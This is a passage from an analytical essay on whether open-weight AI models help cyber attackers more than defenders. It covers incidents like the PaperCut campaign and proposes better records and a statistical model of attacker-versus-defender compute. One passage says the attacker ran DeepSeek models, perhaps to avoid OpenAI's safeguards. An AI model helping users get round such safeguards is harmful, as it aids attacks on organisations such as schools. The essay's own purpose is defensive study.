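A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of new harm. He thought this counted against people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

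On October 30 Lambert wrote that he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" described what was coming, which he now called an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe. He still expected an open release to speed up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk.

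A month of calm was weak evidence, because Interlock used its Cisco flaw for longer than that before anyone outside the group knew. The PaperCut campaign had also already happened when Lambert made his original argument. It showed that an open-weight model could help one attacker reach hundreds of organisations, although the model was from DeepSeek, so the campaign was not evidence about GLM-5.3. But nothing in the record through November resembles the collapse of public infrastructure that the strongest warnings suggested.

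People who think open weights help defenders more than attackers still have a reasonable case. The attacker who got into 600 firewalls used commercial AI services, so keeping weights private would not have stopped that campaign. Defenders sometimes need an open model, as Hugging Face did. When defenders use an open model to fix a bug, the fix protects every user who updates, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

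PaperCut is the hardest case for this view. The attacker used OpenAI's software but ran it with DeepSeek's models, perhaps to avoid OpenAI's safeguards or prices. The victims included many schools, which were probably not using any model to look for flaws in their print servers. Open weights can balance attack and defence only when defenders use them too, or when a supplier uses them to find flaws and its customers install the fixes. How often that happens matters as much to this dispute as the number of attacks.

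### What nobody records

No public dataset records how much compute both sides used in a real attack. GreyNoise timed the PaperCut campaign to the second but could not report how many tokens the attacker used, and nobody has published how much compute the victims or PaperCut itself had used to search the program for flaws. Without such data, nobody can calculate r for that attack or test on real incidents whether r matters.

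Better records for each incident would include:

- the model, version and scaffold on each side, and the tokens or dollars each spent on finding the flaw, building the exploit or fix, and attacking or monitoring the network
- the dates on which each side found the flaw, the fix became public, the victim installed it, the attack began and someone noticed it
- how the attacker learned of the flaw, if anyone can tell
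- how many targets the attacker tried, how many resisted, and what the others lost

Defenders' spending is easier to measure than attackers'. Software makers could publish what they spend on searching each release for flaws, and companies could log what their monitoring costs. GreyNoise says its AI Cyber Index already reports the time and cost of 46 models on three defensive tasks, including attack forensics, but these are tests rather than real incidents.

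To work out what an attack cost the attacker, investigators have to rely on evidence they can seize or capture. An agent's logs may show how many tokens it used, and the working memory that Amazon captured from ARTEX agents might allow a rough estimate. Companies that host models have billing records, but an attacker who runs open weights on private machines leaves none, so investigators would have to estimate the cost from the hardware and running time.

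With enough such records, researchers could separate the effect of compute from that of slow patching. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds and G is the number of days the victim took to install the fix, they could fit

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · ln(r) + g · G

where a, b and g are numbers estimated from the data. If b came out close to zero and g clearly above it, victims would be losing mainly because they patch late. A large b would mean that the compute ratio matters even among victims who patch equally fast. Attacks on zero-days would need a separate analysis, because their victims had no fix to install.

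This would take hundreds of cases. If attackers succeeded 10% of the time when r = 1 and 20% when r = 10, researchers would need about 200 attacked organisations in each group, including those that kept the attacker out, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Organisations rarely report failed attacks, and researchers cannot tell from successful ones alone why some attacks succeed and others fail.

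Attackers with more compute also tend to choose better-defended targets. They might succeed less often than attackers with less compute for that reason alone, which would make compute look useless. Someone would therefore have to record how well each target was protected before the attack, and do so before knowing whether the attack succeeded.
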